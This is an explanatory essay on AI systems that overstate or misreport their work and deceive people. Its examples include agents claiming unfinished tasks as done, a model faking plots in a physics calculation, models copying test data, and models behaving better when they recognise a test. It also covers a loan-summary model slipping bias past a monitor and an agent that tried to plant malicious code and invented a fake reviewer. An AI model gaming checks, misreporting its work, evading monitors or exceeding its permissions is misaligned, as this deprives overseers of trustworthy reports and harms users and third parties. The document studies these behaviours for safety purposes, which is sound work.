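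Even if errors become more persuasive, approval training could still make people safer if it prevents enough of them. In the original reading experiment with the general proxy, reviewers would have accepted about 22 wrong answers in every 100 answers before training and 35 after. If the false positive rate rose just as much in the repaired version, where the share of wrong answers fell from 51 to 28 per cent, accepted errors would fall from about 24 in every 100 answers to 20. This benefit depends on raters being able to check a good part of what they reward.

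### Later models

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off between approval and honesty when it compared a model before and after RLHF. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's answers got the top rating from evaluators, a 48 per cent increase. On a test set about products in a marketplace, the model also made more unverified claims and used more empty rhetoric, weasel words and paltering (misleading people with literally true statements). These figures do not measure how often readers noticed the misleading language.

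*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer experiment that rewarded persuasion directly. Two small Qwen3 models played the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. Each case came with a fixed list of evidence, so a judging model could identify invented claims. The prosecutor's reward depended almost entirely on how far it moved an AI juror towards conviction. Against a sceptical juror, invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

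The researchers also asked the models later whether each claim they had invented was true. The models sometimes accepted a false claim even outside the trial, so not all of the inventions were deliberate deception. Models from later in training were worse at recognising that the same claims were false. One type of reward had apparently produced both strategic deception and honest confusion, and it was impossible to tell which was which from the invented claims alone.

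Inventions from later in training were easier for a given model to identify, whereas in the 2024 experiment the approval-trained model's errors became harder for people to see. A likely explanation is that the AI juror did not penalise crude inventions, so training did not push the model to make them subtle. In the 2024 experiment, the programmers' simple tests did catch crude mistakes, and training on a proxy that imitated those tests left the mistakes they missed. These are all small research models, so the size of the effect could be quite different in products that people use in 2026.

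## Coding and research agents that overstate their work

Developers now hand whole projects to AI agents, which edit files, run commands and then write a report on what they did. The person who set the task may read only the report. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research in April 2026, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt described the work he had found behind such reports. He had mostly been working with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

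### What Greenblatt found

Greenblatt writes that agents often oversell their results, play down problems, and stop early while claiming to have finished. They are most likely to skip the trickier parts of a task, where it isn't obvious whether they have done the work. In one case, he asked Opus 4.5 to change how a program handled simultaneous tasks. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests still passed because they tested the old code. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it had not.

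Another agent ran a script to set up some new computers. The script failed with error messages, but the agent reported that the task was done. Greenblatt found out when he tried to use the computers.

He also used other AIs as reviewers, which helped, especially on straightforward work and when he told the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions. But on hard tasks, the first agent's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the agent had achieved something it hadn't. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for that kind of cheating. Reviewers' verdicts could correlate poorly with real progress, partly because runs that cheated achieved less but looked better.

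These are Greenblatt's impressions, without counts, and his use is unusual. He gives agents very hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for a long time, and he expects less of this behaviour in ordinary programming with a person watching. He also says he has not seen Anthropic's models lie "directly, clearly, and in an obviously intentional way", though one of his examples comes close. He set up an agent so that it could stop only after printing a statement that it had thoroughly completed the task, and it sometimes printed the statement when this was untrue. He calls the statement a lie, but a model that had merely learned to print whatever lets it stop would do the same.

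### How training can put errors where nobody checks

Greenblatt calls the pattern apparent-success-seeking, meaning that the AI tries to appear to have done well across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of its other objectives. He suspects that most of this behaviour comes from a jumble of habits that scored well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning, and he doesn't think the AI has a plan. He also suspects that the main cause is how developers grade tasks that are hard to check. If he is right, the overstatements are mostly errors that training reinforced because they won approval, not strategic deception.

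A notice below *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, recommending the post to readers of the forum LessWrong, argues that training can favour one strategy over another only if the grader can tell their results apart. On a hard-to-check task, the grader (a program, another AI or a person) can't tell work that looks successful from work that is, so both earn the same reward. Looking successful usually takes less effort, so training produces models that aim for that. On easy-to-check tasks, models can look successful only by succeeding, and the same models do well.

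Skipping a difficult part of a task can be less risky for a model than attempting it, as well as less work. Suppose an honest attempt succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and a failed attempt earns no reward. A model that skips the part and reports it as done gets the reward whenever the grader doesn't notice. If the grader notices 90 per cent of skipped parts, skipping is rewarded only 10 per cent of the time and training favours the honest attempt, but if the grader notices only 10 per cent, skipping is rewarded 90 per cent of the time and training favours skipping.

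Errors can therefore be concentrated where checks are weak even if nobody intended it. Suppose that in the office with 1,000 reports, errors arise in proportion to how often the checkers miss them, so a hard report is nine times as likely as a routine one to contain an error. About 32 per cent of errors then fall on the 50 hard reports. The average error does about 5.9 units of expected undetected harm, six times as much as a random error. Twenty such errors do 117 units in total, more than three times as much as the two deliberate lies.

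This calculation assumes that the office and the graders miss the same kinds of errors. An office that can check something the graders couldn't will catch many of these errors, because training did not reward the model for hiding them from a better check.

OpenAI attributed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts which looked successful, according to Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They also suggest that the training tasks may have been so easy that models always did the work they reported, so training could not teach the difference between finishing and claiming to have finished. They did not test which explanation is right. Better graders would help if it is the first, but if it is the second, developers would need to include training tasks that tempt the model to give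 up.

### A physicist who checked every step

Matthew Schwartz, a professor of physics at Harvard, spent the last two weeks of December 2025 supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. His account, *Vibe physics* (2026), appeared on Anthropic's website. The calculation involved a number describing how debris sprays out when electrons and positrons collide. The standard approximations break down at one point in the number's distribution, and the project was to fix the prediction there. Schwartz chose a problem he was confident he could solve himself, and limited himself to giving Claude written instructions.

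Claude worked through a plan of 102 tasks. After finishing 7 of the 14 tasks in the first stage, it announced that it was ready to move on. After three days it had a 20-page draft that looked professional, with plots that matched expectations. When Schwartz read the draft properly, he found that Claude had been adjusting parameters to make the plots match instead of looking for the errors. For one graph he had asked for a band showing three kinds of uncertainty. Claude decided that one kind was too large and left it out, then adjusted the curve to make it smoother. By then, when he asked Claude to double-check its work, it would say that it could find nothing wrong.

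The most serious mistake was in the formula the whole paper depended on. Claude had copied it from a different physical system without adapting it. Schwartz did not notice at first, because the formula looked natural, and he needed hours to confirm that it was the problem. Once he told Claude which part was wrong, it derived a correct version. He also had GPT and Gemini check the calculations. The models caught one another's errors, but in a few places all three missed the same terms.

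Schwartz writes that Claude "faked results, hoping I wouldn't notice". The adjusted plots support the claim that it faked results, but his account doesn't establish what Claude hoped. The wrong formula looks like an ordinary mistake, while the plots look like the work of a system that had learned what a good result looks like. This distinction would have made little difference to a reader of the draft, because the final, correct version of the faked graph looks similar to the fake. Even an expert could not have told from the picture whether the calculation behind it was sound.

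The project still produced a paper that Schwartz is proud of, in two weeks instead of the three to five months he would have needed alone. It succeeded because Schwartz, who checked the work, could have done the calculation himself, which is rarely true of people who ask an AI for help.

### How common is it?

Smyth and colleagues tested Greenblatt's idea by giving twelve models five jobs that involved reviewing a set of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. All the files fitted within each model's working memory, and nobody told the models to cut corners or hide anything. The researchers compared each final report with the log of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the log.

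Even so, in 68 per cent of 1,140 runs the agent left at least one file unread. In 53 per cent of these incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete. In another 27 per cent it did not mention the gap, and in only one in five did it admit it. More capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews than less capable ones.

The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58 per cent of them, compared with 32 per cent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77 per cent, but their users had been warned. Only about 22 per cent of all missed defects came with such a warning.

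These rates are not estimates for ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, and they refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus.

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) checked 435 reports from real programming sessions against the records of the work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of the reports. In a separate set of 339 claims that users challenged and agents then withdrew, 69 per cent overstated success. That share may be inflated, since few users complain that an agent has done more than it said. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, sent the result to the wrong place and reported "Done". Sorting out a challenged claim took 13 minutes of recorded agent time on average, and less than six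 in the typical case, so the errors that people catch are mostly a nuisance.

A much smaller test in 2026 covered one kind of cheating. A developer had asked a coding assistant to improve a spam filter by adding new examples to its instructions, and the assistant had copied in the messages the developer was using to test the filter. The filter's score went up, but only because its instructions now contained the answers. The developer then turned this into an experiment with four models and 20 runs each. After the first answer, the developer complained in a second message that some examples were identical to the test messages and asked for new ones.

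| Model | Copied test messages | Disclosed it | Copied again after the complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0 of 20 runs | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 20 runs | – | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11 of 20 runs | 2 of 11 | 1 of 11 |
| Qwen3-coder | 15 of 20 runs | 0 of 15 | 4 of 15 |

This was one simple task, and not all of the models were the newest. GPT-5 and Sonnet 5 may still copy sometimes, because by the rule of three, 20 clean runs are consistent with a copying rate of up to about 15 per cent. The developer also did not measure how much the copying inflated the filter's score. Still, a reviewer who saw only an improved score could have spotted the copying at once by comparing the two lists of messages.

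In the file reviews, too, it is hard to tell from an agent's final report alone whether it opened a file, but easy to check with the log. An office could easily catch many overstatements by comparing the two automatically. Yang and colleagues tried this with GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model. Given the report, the log and a plain request to find unfaithful claims, it found 60 per cent of them. A version given guidance on the typical kinds of false claim found 87 per cent and raised fewer false alarms. In Greenblatt's experience, too, AI reviewers do better when they are told what to look for. But the comparison left out claims that the human annotators could not settle from the records, and a deceiver would prefer to make claims of that kind.

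### Do models admit it when asked?

In the comments on *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an employee of an AI company accepts that the problem is more common than they had thought, but finds it less frightening than what people once expected of AI this capable. The employee thinks the models misrepresent their work by following simple habits, not by strategically covering up mistakes, and will generally admit a mistake when asked directly. Greenblatt mostly agrees. When an agent had claimed to be finished, he typically found that it would admit it wasn't as soon as he asked whether it had completed all the instructions.

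If this is reliable, it gives users a very easy check, though a committed liar would defeat it. However, an admission is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that agrees with any suspicion will also confess to faults it doesn't have. In the spam-filter experiment, every model received the complaint about copied messages, including the two that had copied nothing word for word. Neither objected, although Sonnet 5 had some reason to accept the accusation, since a few of its examples closely followed the pattern of test messages. Schwartz likewise found that when he pressed Claude for long enough, it gave the answer he seemed to want.

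Other reports describe models that did not admit a problem when asked. One commenter in the same discussion cites an example that Anthropic published about Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model. The model had never started part of a job, and when the user asked why that part was taking so long, it invented technical details and said that checking would delay the work further. The example may come from an early version that Anthropic never released. Tests for deliberate concealment can examine such behaviour more directly than anecdotes from everyday work.

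Some of the overstatement probably comes from lack of ability. Greenblatt says he can't tell whether it does in many of his examples. An agent that solves an easier problem than the one he set may not understand that the result is worthless. Inability is a weaker explanation when an agent names the flaw as soon as it is asked, although noticing a flaw when asked is easier than thinking to look for one.

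### Newer models and a forecast

Developers describe a new model's behaviour and risks in a document called a system card. Greenblatt found Opus 4.5 and 4.6 considerably worse in use than their cards had led him to expect, perhaps partly because he uses them in unusual ways. In its card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic called the model its best-aligned to date "by a significant margin". Greenblatt was sceptical, noting that it still cheated on about 20 per cent of impossible tasks when clearly told not to, much like earlier models. In a separate post, Redwood Research argues that if Mythos Preview had come out of training misaligned, Anthropic's assessment of its alignment would probably have been less reliable, and that other developers' assessments have similar problems.

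Later cards are more specific about overstatement. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for its Claude 5 models include scores for "false completion claims". They also report that the company acknowledges Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents without verifying them. OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding work.

Users have noticed improvements. In Greenblatt's experience, Opus 4.6 left tasks badly incomplete much less often than Opus 4.5, mainly because it could work longer before running out of memory. He also saw it cheat more, but he had begun giving it harder tasks. A commenter on LessWrong found that Opus 4.7, released days after Greenblatt's post, was better at finishing entire jobs.

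In April 2026 Greenblatt estimated a chance of about 70 per cent that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, or at least no longer be among the main obstacles to using AI. He gave a chance of about 45 per cent that it would be virtually eliminated. Both estimates are for tasks as hard for future models as his were for Opus 4.6.

The file-review results from September 2026 suggest that overstatement is unlikely to be eliminated by April 2027. Opus 5 left at least one file unread in 61 of 100 runs and claimed a complete review in 36 of those 61. OpenAI had responded to o3's false claims by training models on impossible tasks and rewarding them for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that change, yet in 94 per cent of their incomplete reviews they either claimed the review was complete or did not mention the gap. A large reduction is still possible, because Smyth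 and colleagues did not test Opus 4.5 or 4.6 and so could not measure how much has changed since Greenblatt wrote.

Greenblatt thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and no program can test the result. Developers have a commercial reason to fix the overstatements their customers notice, and less reason to fix the others. If they fix the ones customers notice, agents will make fewer errors, but a larger share of those errors will be in work that nobody can check.

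## Explanations written to mislead: experiments on what people believe

Greenblatt suspects that most agents that overstate their work have no plan to mislead anyone. A system that did intend to mislead could choose its words to do so, and its falsehoods might then get past readers more often than honest mistakes do. Several experiments are relevant, but most measure how well a wrong explanation persuades people, rather than how much more persuasive it is when written to mislead.

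### A fact-checker that argues for the wrong answer

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) asked 589 Americans to rate 20 news headlines each, about half of them true, from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After rating each headline, participants read feedback from an AI and could revise their rating. About half of the participants saw only a label, "This is true" or "This is false", while the others also saw an explanation. In both groups, roughly half of the feedback was wrong.

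GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, wrote the explanations. The researchers had it complete both "This is true because" and "This is false because" for every headline, so each headline had an honest and a deceptive explanation. They ranked five candidates of each kind automatically, then checked the facts and logic of the best ones themselves. One false headline claimed that Elon Musk had offered to buy Facebook and delete it. The deceptive explanation stated that he had made an offer, and the honest one pointed to a parody website.

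A wrong label with no explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, a little over 40 per cent in each case, so most of the combined effect came from the label.

*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), an earlier version of the paper, also tested about 600 other people on trivia. The label alone was already very effective, and explanations added no significant effect. The researchers suggest that people care less about trivia and so need less convincing. One of their examples reverses the answers. It treats "The black box in a plane is black" as true and an explanation that the box is bright orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange. This may only be a slip in an illustration.

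### Were the deceptive explanations more convincing than honest ones?

The 2025 paper's title refers to a different comparison, in which deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. The analysis plan registered before the experiment did not include this comparison. The project page for MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* also lists a paper whose title makes the weaker claim that deceptive systems are "just as convincing as honest" ones.

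Danry and colleagues think that false explanations may benefit from novelty and emotional content, as fake news does. A simpler possibility is that wrong feedback has more room to change a rating. Suppose someone rates a true headline 4 on a scale of 1 to 5. An honest explanation can raise that rating by at most one point, while a deceptive one can lower it by up to three. If people's first ratings are right more often than wrong, wrong feedback will tend to move them further than right feedback, whether or not the error is deliberate.

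Some of the honest explanations were also poor. One false headline said Michelle Obama thought she and her husband deserved seats on the Supreme Court. The honest explanation began by calling this "a matter of some dispute", while the deceptive one invented a remark at a fundraiser. A better model might have written honest explanations that did as well as the deceptive ones.

In these papers, an explanation is "deceptive" if it argues for the wrong answer. GPT-3 was completing a sentence, and nothing suggests it was trying to make anyone believe anything. Danry and colleagues compare the false explanations to hallucinations. The researchers chose which answers would be wrong and selected the best-written arguments for them. Their result therefore applies to any polished wrong explanation, including an error selected for approval.

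### Logic, reasoning ability and trust

The researchers also looked at whether each explanation was logically valid, meaning that the label would follow if the explanation were true. "Biden has never visited troops in Poland" is false, but it is a valid argument against a headline reporting such a visit. One invalid explanation defended a false headline about an event by describing a bus tour that the same organisation was launching. Even if the tour were real, it would not show that the event was real.

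People rated false headlines 0.35 points lower when the deceptive explanation was invalid than when it was valid. This difference is large enough to cancel the average effect that explanations had beyond that of the label alone. The difference for true headlines was not significant. The evidence is thin because the experiment used only 28 headlines, and the valid and invalid explanations may have differed in other ways. The statistical model also treated all 11,780 ratings as independent, although each person gave 20, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are.

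Learning to spot bad logic would help readers only against liars who argue badly. A liar can also reason validly from an invented fact, and readers then have to check whether the fact is true.

The researchers measured reasoning ability with three questions from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. High scorers were not significantly less affected by wrong feedback, though three questions may be too few to reveal modest protection. People who said they trusted AI more were more affected by wrong labels, and adding an explanation did not significantly change that.

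People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation. Danry and colleagues suggest this was due to overconfidence. But participants rated their knowledge after reading the AI's feedback, and a detailed explanation may have made them feel better informed. The trust questions also came at the end, so being persuaded may have increased people's trust, just as trust may have made them easier to persuade.

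### Mistakes that nobody planned

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, studied explanations that were wrong by accident. They took 200 claims from a collection that people had written from Wikipedia and designed to be hard to verify. For each claim, GPT-3.5 read ten relevant Wikipedia paragraphs, judged whether the claim was true and explained its verdict. Its verdicts were right 78 per cent of the time.

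Eighty people in five groups of 16 then each judged 20 claims as true or false. One group saw only the claim. The other four groups also saw GPT-3.5's explanation, the Wikipedia paragraphs, both, or a pair of AI-written arguments for and against the claim.

| What people saw with the claim | Correct when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Correct when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 49% |
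| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation and paragraphs | 87% | 43% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |

People who read a wrong explanation accepted its verdict 65 per cent of the time. People who saw no explanation got the same claims wrong 51 per cent of the time, so the explanation accounts for only about 14 percentage points. With 16 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points.

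People took about one minute per claim with an explanation and two and a half with the paragraphs, and their overall accuracy was almost the same (74 per cent with explanations, 73 per cent with paragraphs). Compared with the paragraphs, an explanation raised accuracy by 8 points when it was right and lowered it by 19 when it was wrong. Explanations therefore improve accuracy only if the AI is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. More recent models probably pass that mark easily on claims like these, which gives users a good reason to stop reading the sources, but also makes them less likely to catch a rare falsehood.

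Seeing the evidence did not fully protect people either. Those who saw both the paragraphs and a wrong explanation were right 43 per cent of the time, compared with 54 per cent for those who saw the paragraphs alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

### How much could intent add?

Subtracting one experiment's result from the other's wouldn't isolate the effect of intent, because the experiments differed in other ways. Danry and colleagues measured how far ratings of news headlines moved on a five-point scale, while Si and colleagues counted right and wrong verdicts on obscure facts, with a different model and different people.

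However, people accept accidental errors so often that a deliberate lie could improve on them only to a limited extent. If people already accept 65 per cent of wrong explanations, a lie that fooled everyone would succeed only about 1.5 times as often (1/0.65). A realistic improvement would be smaller. The most common reason people gave for rejecting a wrong explanation, in about 41 per cent of rejections, was that it contradicted itself, which a careful liar would avoid. If people had accepted the explanation in all of those cases, acceptance would have risen from 65 to about 79 per cent, a factor of 1.2.

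This ceiling is low because the readers were bad at catching accidental errors. As in the worked example, persuasive writing can raise the rate of missed errors more when checks work well.

To measure the effect of intent directly, researchers would need to give comparable readers wrong answers to the same questions, some produced by accident and some by a system trying to mislead. Neither Danry and colleagues nor Si and colleagues did this. Comparing results across other studies is difficult too. A table in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists studies of how people respond to AI errors, with errors ranging from AI-written misinformation to wrong predictions in a simulated maze. Some studies measured whether people would share a false story and others whether they accepted a prediction, so a difference between two studies may have nothing to do with intent.

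Two newer studies come closer to deliberate deception. In one experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), the AI adviser had instructions to persuade people of one answer, correct or not, and permission to lie. Unlike a fixed explanation, the AI could respond to objections and try to build rapport.

*When AI Persuades* (2026) tested wrong advice whose explanations were framed to keep people's trust. Its 205 participants trusted these explanations almost as much as benign ones. The framing worked best where the advice was hard to verify, so persuasive explanations and placing errors where they are hard to check may reinforce each other. But the comparison with benign advice doesn't show how much participants would have trusted an ordinary mistake.

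### Persuading people without setting out to lie

GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 are very old by 2026 standards. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared newer systems, most of them from 2025 or early 2026, with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, talked to an AI or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes.

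AI raised agreement by about 13 points compared with a chat about something non-political. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition raised it by 8.3 points, professional canvassers by 6.9 and ordinary online recruits by 4.7. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours and stood to win up to £1,000. Coaching them with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

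The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it writes. Its messages averaged 294 words and appeared almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12, and across the different groups, persuaders who made more such claims persuaded people more.

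This was persuasion, which doesn't always involve deception. The AI had instructions to persuade with information, and someone can change their mind about a policy without coming to believe anything false. The researchers measured accuracy with an automated system that checked claims against web searches. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others much less so. The checks show which claims were false, but not whether the model had made a one-off error, repeated a mistake from training or meant to mislead.

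Participants were very bad at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had "lied or made things up". True and false claims were about equally associated with persuasion and with the feeling of having learned a lot.

If that is right, a false claim is no more persuasive than a true one. A liar's advantage is that they can always invent more claims, whereas someone who sincerely argues for a false conclusion may struggle to find 37 true claims that support it. Checking 37 claims would also take more than an hour and a half, over six times as long as the conversation, if each claim took the two and a half minutes that people needed with Wikipedia paragraphs in front of them.

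The fourth study measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of their £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with an unrelated chat, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. The AI could have had this effect without making false statements, because its instructions were to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

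### From surveys to real decisions

In all of these experiments, people had little to lose by being wrong, which might have made them more gullible than someone making a decision at work. But low stakes can't be the whole explanation. The reviewers in Wen and colleagues' experiment earned more for correct judgements but still accepted most of the wrong reading answers after the model was trained for approval. Mata's lawyers had their reputations at stake and didn't look up the cases they cited. A 2024 Anthropic experiment came closer to office work by having people make a business decision with an assistant instructed to mislead them.

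The deceptive AI in the headline experiment was also at an unusual disadvantage, because about half of what it told people was false. Few people would keep using such a tool once they knew this, but participants didn't find out because they never learned the right answers during the experiment. A real deceptive AI that lied once in a thousand answers would have a long record of correct answers before each lie, and none of these experiments measured how much that record would help it deceive people.

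The headline and Wikipedia experiments also did not let a system choose which questions to lie about, so they provide no evidence about the advantage of choosing well.

Persuasion also fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the attitude studies again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from about 13 points to 2. In the donation study, they could no longer detect an effect on a new donation after about four and a half months. This fading offers some protection when a decision is months away, but a false report about a ship's cargo only has to be believed until the boarding party finishes its inspection.

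## Deliberate deception by frontier models, in tests and in one real attempt

In the experiments on belief, researchers decided which answers would be false. To find out how often models choose to mislead people, OpenAI and Apollo Research built simulated tasks that gave a model a chance to hide something. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports problems in leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

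### Covert actions before and after training

The researchers counted covert actions, which they defined as "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". A model can take a covert action without saying anything false, by leaving out something the user needs to know.

OpenAI then trained versions of its o3 and o4-mini models to read a short list of principles and reason about them before acting. The principles forbid covert actions and strategic deception, and require the model to report violations and openly refuse any task it can't do without breaking the rules. To test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar situations, the team used 26 evaluations, comprising more than 180 environments, that different researchers had built independently of the training tasks. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 per cent for o3 and from 8.7 to 0.3 per cent for o4-mini.

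OpenAI's announcement adds that "rare but serious failures remained" but does not count or describe them, so a rate of 0.4 per cent could consist entirely of trivial omissions or include a few grave deceptions.

The training worked less well on conversations that resembled ordinary ChatGPT use. These included situations that might lead a model to deceive, for example by claiming to have improved a user's code when it had not. Deception fell from 31.4 to 14.2 per cent. These figures aren't directly comparable with the others because the researchers measured deception differently. OpenAI does not fully understand why the improvement was smaller.

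One possible reason is that models sometimes recognise a test. When the researchers removed thoughts about being tested from the models' written reasoning, covert actions became more common, and when they inserted such thoughts, covert actions became rarer. The trained models also recognised tests more often than before. Some of the fall from 13 to 0.4 per cent may therefore reflect better behaviour under observation, which would not carry over to real work.

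### A few in a thousand

If a rate of 0.4 per cent applied to every task, an AI service handling ten million tasks a day would produce 40,000 covert actions a day, and someone who gave it 5,000 tasks a year would encounter about 20 a year. But the researchers designed their tests to bring out bad behaviour. If only one ordinary task in 1,000 resembles those tests, and the model takes no covert actions in the rest, the service would produce 40 a day and the same user would encounter one every 50 years on average. Which estimate is closer depends on how often ordinary work resembles the tests.

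The harm also depends on which reports are deceptive. In the office with 1,000 reports, a rate of 0.4 per cent means four deceptive reports. If they are scattered at random, the expected undetected harm is about 4 units, but if all four are hard to check, it is 72.

At o3's original rate of 13 per cent, 130 deceptive reports in 1,000, scattered at random, would cause about 129 units of harm. So if training had taught the model to deceive only where checks are weak, a thirtyfold fall in the rate would have reduced the harm by less than half. Nothing in the study suggests that this happened, but no one could have detected it from the overall rate.

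### Mistake, reflex, role-play or lie

Researchers need to know which outputs are deceptive before they can study where models place their deceptions. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind argue that this is much harder than it looks. They use the same definition of strategic deception as Apollo Research. They had hoped to test methods of detecting deception, but concluded that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest.

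Some misleading behaviour is a reflex. A dog may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, then go out and play. It might be trying to fool its owner, or it might only have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it probably isn't thinking about what the owner believes.

In other cases, the model may be writing a character who lies, rather than trying to deceive the user. One widely used test casts the model as a guard at a secret facility and has the president ask whether there has been a breach, which the guard has reason to hide. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, assured the president that everything was secure, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist might. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

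A model may also be sincerely wrong, because a prompt can change what it treats as true. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim. They think the prompt changed Gemini's belief about its identity, in which case Gemini wasn't lying when it said "I am Qwen."

### Labelling one example

Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a model summarised loan applications and a second copy read the summaries and made the decisions. The experimenters had deliberately biased the data so that training rewarded decisions favouring certain nationalities. A monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe applicants from disfavoured countries more critically, which got past the monitor and still influenced the decision.

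Someone who saw only one harsh summary might take it for an honest assessment or a random error. Comparing many summaries would rule out random error, because the harshness varies with nationality, but it would leave two explanations. The model may choose its words because it expects the monitor to object to plainer ones, which would be strategic deception. Or training may have reinforced harsh words for some nationalities because they earned more reward, and the model may be unaware of the monitor.

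Smith and colleagues think the second explanation is more likely because the task is so narrow, but they say confirming it would take further investigation. In general, they recommend changing what a model believes and observing whether its behaviour changes. Here, a researcher might tell the model that nobody will monitor the next summary. If the model had been hiding nationality from the monitor, it might now mention it, whereas if the omission was a reflex, it would still leave it out. This test could mislead, because the model might not believe the researcher.

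The rejected applicants suffer the same harm whether or not the deception was deliberate, but the distinction matters for predicting what the model will do in other tasks. A reflexive bias about nationality is unlikely to affect a report on ship cargoes, while a habit of working out what a monitor will miss might.

A model's written reasoning often makes it easier to label its behaviour as deceptive or honest. Current models find it hard to carry out a complicated deception without writing out a plan, and a written intention to mislead is strong evidence of deception. However, this method labels every deception without a written plan as honest. Smith and colleagues consider it sound for current models but doubt that it will remain so. They suggest that agents may provide clearer evidence than chatbots, because an agent's actions can contradict its statements.

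### The agent and the maintainer

An agent did this in July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published that August, the institute was running a difficult cybersecurity exercise on simulated networks. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the test conditions differed from those of public use.

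AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two of these in a single run. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took the other 17 across nine of its 43 runs, though most were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

That agent tried to add malicious code to a real, publicly used program. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had mistakenly concluded that this would give it control of a computer in the exercise. The program's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, had nothing to do with the test.

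Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, found the proposed change and posted a public warning. The agent replied that the change was harmless. It used a second account to pose as an engineer in Germany who had reviewed the code and found nothing wrong, and who urged the maintainer to accept it. The agent also replaced the malicious code and claimed to have left it in by accident. Demir told Reuters, in a report carried by Carrier Management (2026), that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He stood by his warning, and the maintainer rejected the change.

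When somebody became sceptical, the agent changed its story and invented a witness. One would expect this of a system that responds to what people believe, so a reflex is an unlikely explanation. Nobody had instructed the agent either to deceive people or not to. AISI says that deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task, and that it had never seen these risks so clearly in the real world without specific prompting.

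### Why the human check held

Demir ran the code in an isolated environment and asked Claude, a chatbot from the same developer as the agent, to help him evaluate it. This let him test the code without trusting its author or anyone who vouched for it. The agent's excuse about an accident was much harder to check, but nobody had to settle whether the excuse was true before rejecting the code.

The procedure also helped, because no change could enter the program without the maintainer's approval. Refusing a change did very little harm, so a well-founded doubt was enough to reject it. In the case of the false report about the Chinese ship, nobody on shore could test the cargo, and ignoring the report would have done serious harm if it had been true.

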